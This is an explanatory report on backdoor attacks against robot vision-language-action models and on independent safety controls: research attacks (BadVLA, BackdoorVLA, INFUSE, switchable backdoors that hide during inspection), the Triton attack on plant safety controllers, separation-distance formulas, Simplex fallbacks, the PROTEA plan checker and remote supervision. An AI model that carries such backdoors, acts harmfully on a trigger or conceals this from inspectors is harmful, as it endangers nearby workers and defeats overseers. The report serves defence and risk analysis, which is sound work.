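*TMT* (2026), a study of how to detect these backdoors, illustrates three attacks on a robot that is supposed to put a can of soup and some tomato sauce in a basket. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. Under GoBA, it picks up and carries a box labelled toxic instead. Under DropVLA, it reaches for the right object, but the gripper opens at the wrong time. Depending on the attack, an attacker can spoil the task, choose a single action, or substitute a different task.

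Making the robot fail its task is the easiest goal for an attacker. *BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack aimed at customers who pay another company to train their models. Li and colleagues later tested it on three openly available models, OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. With the trigger present, the robot failed nearly 100% of its simulated tasks.

That figure counts every failure, including those the model would have made anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how large it can be. Its untampered OpenVLA failed 32.3% of its tasks with the trigger object in view, while an improved version of the same model failed only 5.8%. The attack therefore caused most of the near-total failure under BadVLA, but the figure should be compared with an untampered model's failure rate.

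Making the robot complete a different task is harder, because the arm must approach, grasp, carry and place the attacker's chosen object while reacting to new camera images. Li and colleagues built an attack called BackdoorVLA to do this. It succeeded in 75% of simulated trials on OpenVLA and 52% on SpatialVLA. For π0-fast, the paper's results table gives 48%, but its introduction gives 43%. On the long tasks, the three models' rates were only 19%, 21% and 44%.

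BackdoorVLA normally used an object and a phrase together as its trigger. The phrase alone worked better, with an average success rate of 66.7%, compared with 58.4% for the two together and 46.2% for the object alone. In the warehouse, an attacker who could place ordinary written orders might therefore not need to enter the building.

To see how little poisoned data such an attack requires, Huang and colleagues then limited it to 1% of the recorded demonstrations the robot learns from. They tested four models on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. Their method made the robot complete the attacker's task in 78.2% of triggered trials, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier method. Without the trigger, the robot's success rate at its proper tasks was on average 3.8 percentage points lower than published results for clean models.

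Huang and colleagues had full access to the model, controlled its training and used that access to design the trigger object, so their results don't show that someone who can only add a few recordings to a training set could hijack a robot. In one group of tasks, their method reached 86.4% with the designed object but only 20.4% with an ordinary one. The earlier methods, which used fixed triggers and trained on clean and poisoned recordings together, are a better guide to what an outsider could achieve at this level of poisoning.

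The same experiments show why a failed hijacking can still be dangerous. With every method, the arm nearly always approached the attacker's object, and the weaker methods failed only at later stages. In one test of GoBA, the share of trials that completed each stage fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. In a similar test of BackdoorVLA, it fell by 45 points between releasing the object and leaving it stable on the plate. The attack counts as failed if the object falls off the plate, but if a warehouse arm dropped a box in the same way, it may land on someone.

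### Backdoors that survive further training

A company that buys a robot model usually fine-tunes it on recordings of its own shelves, tools and products. This can weaken a backdoor considerably. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted the BadVLA backdoor in OpenVLA and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. Afterward, the attack's average score in LIBERO was only 31.7%.

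They then developed INFUSE, an attack for someone who can alter a model before its release but cannot influence what buyers do with it. It places the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. After the same clean fine-tuning, INFUSE scored 95.3%, compared with 42.2% when the backdoor was spread through the whole model and 10.8% when it was placed in the parts that change most. As with the software agents that Zhan and colleagues studied, how well a backdoor survives depends heavily on whether the attacker prepared it for later training.

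Some backdoors survive further training without this preparation. Huang and colleagues trained their tampered model for 5,000 more steps on clean recordings, and the attack's success rate fell only from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's normal performance also fell by 5 percentage points, so general damage to its skills probably caused part of the drop in the attack's success rate.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues also tried INFUSE on a real Franka Research 3 arm. The tasks were knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one into a box. The average attack score was 79.8%, compared with 36.6% for BadVLA. They calculate the score as:

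attack score = (1 − S_trigger / C_trigger) × (S_normal / C_normal)

S is the tampered model's success rate at its proper task, and C is the clean model's. The labels show whether the trigger was present. The score is high when the tampered model fails with the trigger and performs normally without it.

For the box task, the clean model succeeded 18% of the time with or without the trigger object in view. The tampered model succeeded 18% of the time without it and 2% with it. The score is (1 − 2/18) × (18/18), or 88.9%. This high score reflects a rise in the failure rate from 82% to 98%, which doesn't show that an attacker can control the robot almost at will. Across all three tasks, the clean model succeeded only 29.3% of the time. The trigger clearly had an effect, but a supervisor might not notice the extra failures in such an unreliable robot.

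### Backdoors that an attacker can switch off

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) added a second control word to the backdoor. When the physical part of the trigger is present, one word in the instruction activates the harmful behaviour and the other suppresses it, so the robot acts normally. An attacker could use the suppressing word during an inspection, and an investigator who recreated the scene of an accident without the activating word would probably see nothing wrong.

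They planted two backdoors of this kind in SmolVLA, a small openly released model, using recordings from a low-cost arm called the SO-100. The attacks succeeded on 63% to 71% of recorded camera frames, and on none when the suppressing word was present. On OpenVLA in simulation, the success rate was 24% to 50%, and at most 3% with the suppressing word.

Syeda and Elmahallawy calculated these rates on recorded frames and counted an attack as successful if the first movement the model predicted was close enough to the attacker's chosen movement. The rates therefore don't measure whether a robot completed a task. In one follow-up test, 66.7% of the 50 movements in a predicted sequence matched. The tampered models completed 83% to 91% of clean tasks, about the same as models with other backdoors. Syeda and Elmahallawy describe clean-task performance as perfect only in the sense that the attacker's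 movement did not appear on clean frames.

The trigger would also be awkward to use. It includes a slightly false reading of the arm's posture, which the researchers fed to the model at every step regardless of the arm's real position. An attacker would need to alter that reading while the robot was running and also add words to its instructions. The researchers poisoned 20% of the training data, a far larger share than Huang and colleagues did.

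To illustrate the idea, Syeda and Elmahallawy scripted a real robot arm to drift sideways and miss its grasp after the activating word. No poisoned model was controlling the arm.

### How much testing took place on real robots

The table gives the success rates when the trigger is present. They are not directly comparable, because some measure failures at the proper task and others measure completion of the attacker's task. The rate for TabVLA, an attack that makes the gripper open, comes from the comparison by Li and colleagues.

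| Attack | Robot and tasks | Success in simulation or on recorded data | Success on a real robot | Share of testing on real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuTRAP | Household plans; UR5e arm serving an apple | 97.3–100% of harmful steps appeared | Shown, with no rate | One demonstration |
| BadVLA | LIBERO tasks; Franka arm with a bottle, cup and box | 98–100%; 31.7% on OpenVLA after fine-tuning | 36.6% after fine-tuning | None in the test by Li and colleagues; three tasks in the INFUSE study |
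| TabVLA | LIBERO tasks; Franka arm moving food | 74–97% | 20% | One of three models |
| BackdoorVLA | LIBERO tasks; Franka arm moving food | 48–75% | 50% | One of three models |
| INFUSE | LIBERO and other simulated tasks; Franka arm with a bottle, cup and box | 86–95% after fine-tuning | 79.8% after fine-tuning | Three of 15 task results |
| Sparse poisoning | LIBERO tasks; AgileX PiPER arm with toy fruit, bowls and cups | 78.2% | 57.5% | 80 of 8,080 triggered trials, or 1% |
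| Switchable backdoors | SO-100 recordings; LIBERO tasks | 63–71% on recordings; 24–50% in simulation | Not tested | None |

Li and colleagues report 200 trials for their hardware tests but do not make clear whether this is the total or the number for each attack. TabVLA's success rate fell the most, from 94% in simulation, with a visual trigger on the same model, to 20% on the real arm. BackdoorVLA still succeeded 50% of the time, though the real tasks differed from the simulated ones and the robot completed only 60% of its normal tasks.

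Huang and colleagues give the clearest account of physical trials. They trained one model on four tasks, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each, and then ran 80 trials with the trigger present. The robot arm failed its proper task in 72 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46, or 57.5%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. In simulation, the same type of model had completed the attacker's task 80.3% of the time.

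Part of this gap reflects the robot's limited skill. Without the trigger, the tampered model completed 60% of its proper tasks on the real arm, compared with 62.5% for a clean model. In the longest task, the tampered model completed the attacker's job in 14 of 20 trials with the trigger, but its proper job in only 6 of 20 without it, probably because the attacker's job was shorter. As robots get better at ordinary work, a backdoor that directs the same skills towards a harmful task may become more reliable too.

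None of these success rates measures the chance that a person gets hurt. A simple estimate would be:

injuries per day = n × p × r × s

Here n is how often the trigger appears each day, p is the chance that the model then misbehaves, r is the chance that the resulting movement hits someone hard enough to injure them, and s is the chance that nothing stops it first. The experiments estimate only p. Suppose a trigger appears ten times a day in the warehouse, p is 0.575, r is 0.01, and no safeguard works, so s is 1. That gives an average of 0.0575 injuries a day, or about one every 17 days. If people are never within reach, r is zero and nobody is injured, even if the backdoor works every time. A dropped load in a busy aisle could make r much larger than 0.01.

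### Whether a tampered model has injured anyone

None of the robot backdoor studies described here reports a real injury from a tampered AI model. They present harm to people as a possibility, and their physical tests used toys and household objects. In the confirmed tampering cases described earlier, the altered instructions affected Grok's posts and Amazon's coding assistant, not machinery.

Researchers who build attacks have not reported injuries from tampered models, but this is weak evidence that none have occurred, because these researchers do not survey workplace or traffic accidents. An accident investigator might also record a robot's sudden movement as a malfunction without comparing its model's weights with a clean copy.

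There may also have been few opportunities for such an injury so far. Popular Science describes robots that respond to natural speech as a nascent technology, although several companies are developing them for work alongside people. A short record with few exposed workers cannot show that the risk will stay low as these robots spread.

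## Safety systems that work independently of the AI

The last part of the estimate of injuries per day was the chance that nothing stops a dangerous movement in time. A safety controller lowers that chance without relying on the model.

### How a safety controller overrides the machine

In a typical arrangement, the AI's commands reach the motors through the motion controller, but the motors draw their power through a switch that only the safety controller can keep closed. In simplified form:

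movement = command × permission

The safety system's permission signal for the robot arm is either 1 or 0. At 0, the power goes off, brakes clamp the joints, and the model's command has no effect. The arm stops even if a tampered model sends a command for its fastest swing.

The switch opens unless the controller keeps sending a signal, so a broken wire or a failed controller also stops the robot. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, describes similar equipment in plants. Safety controllers there run separately from the normal control system and usually operate actuators that prevent that system from continuing. Their output cards can switch to a safe setting if the main processors fail. E&E News compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker, which trips automatically.

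The controller also needs its own measurements. If it got the arm's speed from the same software the AI uses, an intruder could alter that software to report 0.5 metres per second while the arm moved at 3. The warehouse robots therefore need separate speed sensors and a separate scanner for detecting people. According to Dragos, plant owners often share a network and sensor data between the two systems to save money.

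### How far a moving robot must stay from a person

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 covers robots that share a workspace with people. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before it can touch anyone. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common version with three zones. The robot runs at full speed while the person is far away, slows down when they come nearer, and stops when they enter the closest zone.

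The size of the closest zone comes from this formula:

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S is the smallest permitted distance between the person and the robot. The person approaches at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and its stopping time T_s. The robot continues at speed v_r while it reacts, then covers the distance S_s while braking. C adds a margin for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor's edge before it is detected, and Z_d and Z_r add margins for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

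Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. Before margins:

- the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m
- the robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m while reacting
- the robot covers ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking

At 1 metre per second, the total is 0.89 m. At 3 metres per second, the same brakes need 0.9 seconds to stop the robot. The person then covers 1.6 m, and the robot travels 0.3 m before braking and 1.35 m while braking, for a total of 3.25 m. Tripling the speed multiplies the braking distance by nine and also gives the person more time to walk closer.

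This is why the speed limit must be out of the AI's reach. For example, a safety controller might stop the robot when someone is 0.89 m away, while only the model's own software keeps the speed down to 1 metre per second. An intruder removes that limit, and the robot drives at 3 metres per second. When the controller detects a person standing still at 0.89 m, it cuts the power. The robot covers 0.3 m before the brakes act and is still moving at about 2.25 metres per second when it hits the person. The controller worked as designed, but its stopping distance was correct only for a slower robot. To prevent this, the safety controller must measure the speed and enforce the limit itself, and the server that delivers model updates must not be able to change that limit.

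Published examples show how much the distance depends on settings. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates about 0.8 m for a small UR3 arm at 0.5 metres per second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates only 0.236 m, before some margins, for a larger UR10e arm with a maximum speed of 5 metres per second. It assumes the arm reacts in 0.004 seconds and stops within 0.1 seconds and 0.05 m. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds travels 0.25 m, so the figure holds only if the stopping limits keep the arm well below its top speed. Otherwise, the distance would be about 0.44 m. Somebody chose these values during set-up, and an intruder who can change them can shrink the zone without touching the AI.

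A controller can also work backwards from the measured distance to the highest safe speed, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If a is the braking rate, rearranging the formula gives:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a T_r)² + 2a(S − C)) − a T_r − v_h

With the warehouse robot's brakes and no margins, the speed limit is about 2.1 m/s when the person is 2 m away and 0.5 m/s when they are 0.5 m away. The limit is zero at 0.16 m, the distance the person can walk before the brakes act.

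The specification's other method, power and force limiting, permits contact with a moving robot as long as the impact is gentle enough. It treats the body as a spring with stiffness k and sets a maximum force F_max for each part of the body. The speed limit is:

v_max = F_max / √(k μ), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

Here m_r and m_h are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With invented values of 150 newtons for the force, 25,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, and 20 kg and 40 kg for the masses, the arm may move at up to 0.26 metres per second. The calculation depends on the robot's real moving mass, so if the arm picks up a heavy box and nothing outside the AI registers the weight, the permitted speed will be too high.

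### Why failure probabilities don't cover attackers

Engineers rate a safety function by how likely it is to fail when needed. The standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For a function needed no more than once a year, level 1 allows a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level divides both limits by ten. ISO 13849 defines a related scale for machinery, called performance levels.

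Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel becomes dangerous once in ten years, and the safety controller fails on one such occasion in a thousand. Engineers call the dangerous event a demand. The expected number of accidents is:

0.1 demands a year × 0.001 = 0.0001 accidents a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years. Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if the controller is no more likely to fail during a demand than at any other time. This assumption is reasonable for failures caused by worn parts and stray bit flips, which are unrelated to the pressure in the vessel.

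Redundancy relies on components failing independently. The Triconex safety controller, which many industries use, has three processors that run the same program and vote on each result. If one disagrees with the other two, the controller takes it out of service. Suppose each processor has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. But if an intruder installs the same altered program on all three, they can all produce the same wrong result, and the vote will not detect it.

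An intruder can also choose when the demand occurs. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone breaks into the plant, and a 10% chance that this intruder disables the safety controller and then forces the pressure up. That adds:

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 accidents a year

The attack contributes ten times as much as random failure, and the total becomes 0.0011. Both percentages are invented, and a real plant would have little evidence for its own, but the example shows where extra money would help. A controller that is ten times more reliable reduces the total only to 0.00101. If the owner instead makes the controller harder to reprogram, so that the 10% falls to 1%, the total drops to 0.0002.

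Equipment with no software can help against both kinds of failure, and an intruder cannot reprogram it over the network. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends physical layers such as pressure relief valves and barriers that contain spilled material, along with safety logic built from relays. If a relief valve in the example failed one time in a hundred, independently of everything else, the total would fall to 0.000011.

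### The Triton attack on a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders reached the Triconex controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Jeffries and colleagues describe the attack as the first publicly reported case of malware aimed at this kind of safety system. E&E News identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, based on interviews and non-public documents. Jeffries and colleagues, however, wrote that no third party had confidently identified the victim. The attack did not involve AI, but the controllers had the same function as those on the warehouse robots.

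The intruders got into the company's office network through a badly configured firewall and spent at least a year there before reaching the safety system. Their malware, which researchers named Triton, altered the controllers' firmware in memory. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), this gave them complete remote control of the safety system. They could have changed the conditions under which it shut the plant down, or prevented it from doing so.

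E&E News counted at least six compromised controllers. Each had a physical key switch, and the malware could overwrite a controller only if staff had left its switch in the "program" position. Dragos states that the "run" position would have blocked arbitrary changes to the logic. A switch turned by hand could therefore have stopped an attack that got past the network's defences.

On a Saturday in June 2017, a controller shut down part of the plant for no apparent reason. Schneider Electric, the controller's manufacturer, tested the unit on site and in its laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. On 4 August at 7:43 p.m., two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again. Engineers in the control room saw nothing abnormal on their screens or on the plant floor. Investigators then searched more widely and found the malware. The plant stayed down for more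 than a week.

The malware was discovered because of its own bugs. ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage* quotes researchers at the security company FireEye, who found that the program code failed a check between the redundant processors, and the controllers then moved to a safe state. The check is a safeguard against random faults, and it caught the attack only because the attackers had made a mistake. If their code had run identically on all the processors, it would probably have passed the check.

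Nobody has established publicly what the intruders wanted. FireEye had "moderate confidence" that they shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. People who spoke to E&E News thought the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait. Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the exact safety implications were unknown. It thought attackers were more likely to use such an attack to shut a plant down than to cause physical destruction, which requires detailed knowledge of the plant.

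The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence research institute. It alleged that he and others designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while they appeared normal. The department notes that defendants are presumed innocent. The malware's design is good evidence that the intruders wanted to be able to make the plant unsafe, but much weaker evidence that they had decided to do so.

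Disabling a safety controller does not cause an accident unless something else goes wrong. The intruders at this plant could have caused that second fault too, since E&E News reports that they had also breached the normal control system. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the investigation, described the worst case as a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide or an explosion. In the invented example, too, one intruder both disables the protection and creates the danger it guards against.

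Based on how the intruders got in, the FBI recommends an isolated network for safety systems, locked cabinets for the controllers, regular audits of the keys, and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a key is in the "program" position. Isolation is inconvenient because engineers must walk to a dedicated workstation to change the safety program, but Dragos points out that these changes should be much rarer than changes to normal controls. Similarly, the warehouse's model might get a new version every night, but the speed limit near people could stay the same for years.

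### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

A safety controller that only cuts the power suits a robot on a flat floor, but a vehicle at speed or a drone in the air may need to keep steering. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, lets a machine keep operating after its main controller starts behaving incorrectly.

One such design has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the machine and may be too complicated for anyone to verify. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the machine safe when starting from any state in a known set. A small switching program checks the machine's state many times a second and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that set.

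The switch has to allow for the worst command the complex controller could give before the next check. Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 1 metre per second, the switch checks every 0.1 seconds, and the motors can accelerate the robot at 2 metres per second squared. The simple controller brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared. If the complex controller accelerates at the maximum rate until the next check, the robot travels 0.11 metres and reaches 1.2 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another 0.216 metres. The switch must therefore act about 0.33 metres from the shelf, although the robot needs only 0.15 metres to brake from its present speed.

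The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller beyond the physical limits of the motors. This makes the design useful against tampering, because the robot would still stop before the shelf even if the model's weights contained an undiscovered backdoor. Engineers need to verify and protect only the two small programs.

Sha and colleagues designed Simplex mainly for software faults, and an intruder can break conditions that a fault would not affect. If all three parts run on one computer, someone who controls it can rewrite the switch. The proof also fails if the intruder falsifies the position readings or weakens the brakes. Some actions also cannot be corrected afterwards. Once the gripper has opened above a person's head, no controller can catch the box, so the switch would have to stop the gripper from opening.

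CISA and its partners recommend something similar for plants without using the name. They advise plant owners to set thresholds at which an AI-enabled process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to give operators a way to bypass or replace the AI. The fallback works only if the conventional system is still installed and maintained.

### Hazards that fixed limits miss

Speed, distance and force are easy to measure, but they don't capture everything that makes a movement dangerous. In the MuTRAP experiment, the tampered planner sent a robot to cut a toy hand with a toy knife. A robot could make the same movement with a real blade at 0.1 metres per second, far below most speed limits.

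The protection then depends on the robot's safety method. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier example, the separation formula gives about 0.22 m at this speed, so the arm would have to stop before the blade reached anyone the sensors could see. By contrast, a limit on impact force permits contact. If the arm pushes with 20 newtons through a padded gripper that touches 400 square millimetres of skin, the pressure is 0.05 newtons per square millimetre. The same push through a blade edge that touches 1 square millimetre produces 400 times that pressure. A force limit that is safe for the bare gripper does not protect against the knife, and the safety controller has no information about what the gripper is holding.

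A combination of steps can also be dangerous. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues give the example of a household robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Every movement could be slow and gentle. In the warehouse, a tampered model could make a robot park across a fire exit or leave a heavy box on the edge of a high shelf without exceeding any limit.

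Engineers can write extra rules for specific hazards. For example, a tool holder could signal that it contains a blade, and the safety controller could then block movement whenever a person is within reach. Researchers have also written rules in formal logic, so that software can check a robot's plan against them before the robot moves. But someone has to anticipate each hazard, and rules written for one workplace often transfer badly to another.

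### PROTEA: a language model that checks robot plans

Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, tried to avoid writing rules by having a language model judge whether each step of a plan is harmful. The team overlaps with the one behind MuTRAP. PROTEA works as follows:

1. It removes objects that the plan doesn't use from the description of the room.
2. It gives a judge model the next action, the current state of the room and the actions so far.
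3. If the judge labels the action malicious, the robot stops.
4. Otherwise, a second call to a language model predicts how the action will change the room, and the process repeats with the next step.

The running record matters because steps that are harmful only in combination may be far apart. Throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it earlier. The researchers ran a plan of this kind on a real UR5e arm to show that a robot could execute it.

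To measure accuracy, the researchers took 750 ordinary plans from the household simulator VirtualHome and created malicious versions by inserting harmful behaviours from a set of 91 they had written. The harmful steps were next to each other in the easy cases and separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. The researchers tested six language models as judges and compared PROTEA with a simpler method, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full description of the room once.

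Precision is the share of flagged plans that really were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge model | Precision, one reading | Recall, one reading | Precision, PROTEA | Recall, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |
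| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% | No exact figure | Higher |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% | No exact figure | Higher |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% | No exact figure | Higher |

The step-by-step method helped the three models that missed the most malicious plans. With the other three, it caught about the same share of malicious plans but raised many more false alarms. With Grok-3-mini, about 31 of every 100 flagged plans were harmless, compared with 7 when the model read the plan once. The judges often treated wasteful or repeated actions, such as throwing away clean towels or turning on a light after switching off another, as attacks. Popular Science quotes Zhang, one of the researchers, as calling PROTEA "reasonably accurate". That is fair for a research prototype, but with a recall of 94.6% it still misses about one malicious plan in 19.

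These figures also do not cover attacks in which a robot directly injures a person. The six categories of harm were fire, electrical hazards, property damage, harm to animals, loss of important items, and poisoning or contamination, so the table does not show how often PROTEA would catch the knife plan. The judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may do better, but how much better is untested.

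PROTEA also assumes that nobody has tampered with the judge and that the description of the room is accurate. If the judge and the planner run on the same altered model, one intrusion compromises both. If a tampered perception program labels a hand as an apple, even an unaltered judge will approve the cut. PROTEA could not check the warehouse robots, because it reads written steps and their single model outputs movements directly.

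CISA and its partners would not let such a check replace a safety controller. In December 2025 they advised that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can invent plausible but false information. They also warned that AI systems may be too slow for industrial control. Under the separation formula, if a language model took 2 seconds to recognise a danger, the warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second would need 5.83 m of clear space instead of 0.89 m.

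A plan checker can still be useful if it can refuse plans but cannot relax limits. If it misses an attack, people are no worse protected than they would be without it, provided that nobody has weakened the other safeguards because of the checker. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose the warehouse runs 10,000 plans a day, one of them is malicious, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 500 false alarms a day and at most one real one, and the supervisor watching sixty robots would have to tell them apart.

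## What changes when human operators are removed

People who run dangerous machines also protect others from them. An experienced operator notices when a motor sounds wrong, doubts a display that doesn't match what they can see, refuses an order that would hurt someone, and works the equipment by hand when the controls fail. If sixty people drove forklifts in the warehouse, each could do these things on the spot. The remote supervisor who replaces them depends on screens fed by computers that an intruder may have altered.

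### What operators did during past attacks

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, altered the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It damaged the machines while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The operators were trained to recognise a fault, but they relied on these false readings. By most accounts, staff went on replacing broken centrifuges without suspecting the controllers.

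An operator who doubts a display needs another way to check it. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to train staff to compare an AI system's output with other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. A worker in the aisle can see that a robot is moving even if its status screen shows it as stopped. The remote supervisor would need information that doesn't pass through the robots' software, such as video from a ceiling camera with a separate connection.

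In December 2015, attackers took remote control of computers at several Ukrainian electricity companies and opened circuit breakers at their substations. Some operators immediately saw the cursor moving across their screens but could not take back control. The attackers also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control rooms could not close the breakers again. Crews drove out, closed them by hand and restored power within hours. Nobody can operate a breaker's manual control over a network, and the key switch in the Triton attack has the same advantage. The companies also needed enough people who knew how to operate the breakers by hand.

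An attack on a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, in April 2025 went undetected for four hours after intruders opened a valve, according to Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025). Officials suspect that the intruders got in through a weak password on the dam's web-based control panel, SANS reports. The owner discovered the incident on 7 April and told the authorities three days later.

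WaterISAC's *Threat Actors’ Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025), a notice from a US group that shares security warnings among water companies, puts the extra flow at 497 litres per second, or about 7,200 cubic metres over the four hours it went unnoticed. Nobody was hurt, because the riverbed could take 20,000 litres per second, about forty times the extra flow. A chemical release that went unnoticed for four hours at a plant could have killed people. Someone standing near the dam's valve would probably have heard or seen the water much sooner.

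These attacks don't show whether a person would refuse a harmful order, because the intruders sent their commands directly to the equipment, and a networked, motorized valve can open without anyone's consent.

Remote workers guide robotaxis when the cars are unsure what to do. All seven companies that answered a US senator's inquiry gave assurances that their software would ignore dangerous guidance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, contrasts these assurances with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The board found that a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. This case shows that robotaxis' ability to refuse bad guidance is less dependable than the companies suggest, though one case can't establish how often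 they accept it.

### Skills that fade without practice

The people who remain after automation may be less able to help than their predecessors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. They also lose the skill of running it by hand if they never practise, and a failure is likely to be unusual and to demand more skill than normal work.

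Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. If a warehouse robot's wheel starts to drag, the motion controller applies more power and the robot keeps to its path. The supervisor sees no sign of the problem until the controller can no longer compensate, and then has to deal with a serious fault that seems sudden.

Bainbridge's argument also explains why the problem may appear late. The first supervisor of the sixty robots might be a former forklift driver who knows how a badly stacked load behaves, but that person's successor may never have moved a pallet. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

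Her conclusion applies most strongly where stopping is difficult or dangerous. Pressing a stop button and walking away from a warehouse robot on a flat floor takes little skill, but shutting down a chemical process safely or restoring a power grid in the right order takes knowledge that a person can forget.

In December 2025, CISA and its partners also warned that heavy reliance on AI may cause plant staff to lose the manual skills they need during an AI failure or an outage, and that staff may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it. They recommend writing procedures for every intervention and keeping people involved in decisions, partly so that they stay in practice. They also advise plant owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop.

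The guidance gives no figures for how much skill operators lose or how quickly, so a plant owner can't use it to decide whether staff need to practise monthly or yearly. The owner could learn more by switching off the AI during a planned exercise and timing how long a shift takes to run the process safely without it.

### One supervisor for sixty robots

Remote supervision works because machines rarely need help at the same time. Suppose each warehouse robot needs three minutes of the supervisor's attention every five hours, perhaps because a box has fallen across its path. The share of the supervisor's time that these calls take up is:

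load = n × s / T = 60 × 3 / 300 = 0.6

Here n is the number of robots, s is the length of a call in minutes, and T is the average time between one robot's calls. The supervisor is busy 60% of the time.

Calls don't arrive evenly, so some robots have to wait. If calls arrive at random and each takes exactly three minutes, a standard formula gives the average wait:

wait = s × load / (2 × (1 − load)) = 3 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 2.25 minutes

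With 80 robots, the load is 0.8 and the average wait is about six minutes. With 100, the supervisor has no spare time. An owner who sees a wait of just over two minutes may well decide there is room for more robots.

This calculation assumes that robots need help independently of one another. If an intruder alters the shared model so that all sixty call at once, the supervisor needs 60 × 3 = 180 minutes to help them all. By then, around 15 of the robots helped earlier would have called again for ordinary reasons. The backlog could be even larger, because the supervisor can free a robot without correcting its model, and the robot may soon get stuck again.

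Hiring more people would shorten the queue, but few companies would pay for enough of them. Clearing sixty calls in 15 minutes takes twelve supervisors, each of whom would be busy only 5% of the time on a normal day.

Tampering could also stop a machine from requesting human help, and real services often rely on those requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote agents do not continuously monitor vehicles. They respond to requests from the car's driving software, which can reject their answers. This is efficient when the software is sound. But if an intruder altered it so that it never requested help, the agents might not know that anything was wrong.

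According to Waymo, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Outsiders can't work out how busy these agents are without knowing how often the cars send requests for help. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose that figure, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

A remote supervisor is also too slow to prevent a sudden movement. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. Suppose the warehouse link takes 250 milliseconds in each direction and the supervisor needs one second to react. A robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 1.5 metres before it received the order to stop. The safety controller in the earlier example reacts within 0.1 seconds, so the robot would travel at most 10 centimetres before it reacted.

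### San Francisco's robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Many of Waymo's robotaxis sent requests for help at the same time, although nobody had attacked them.

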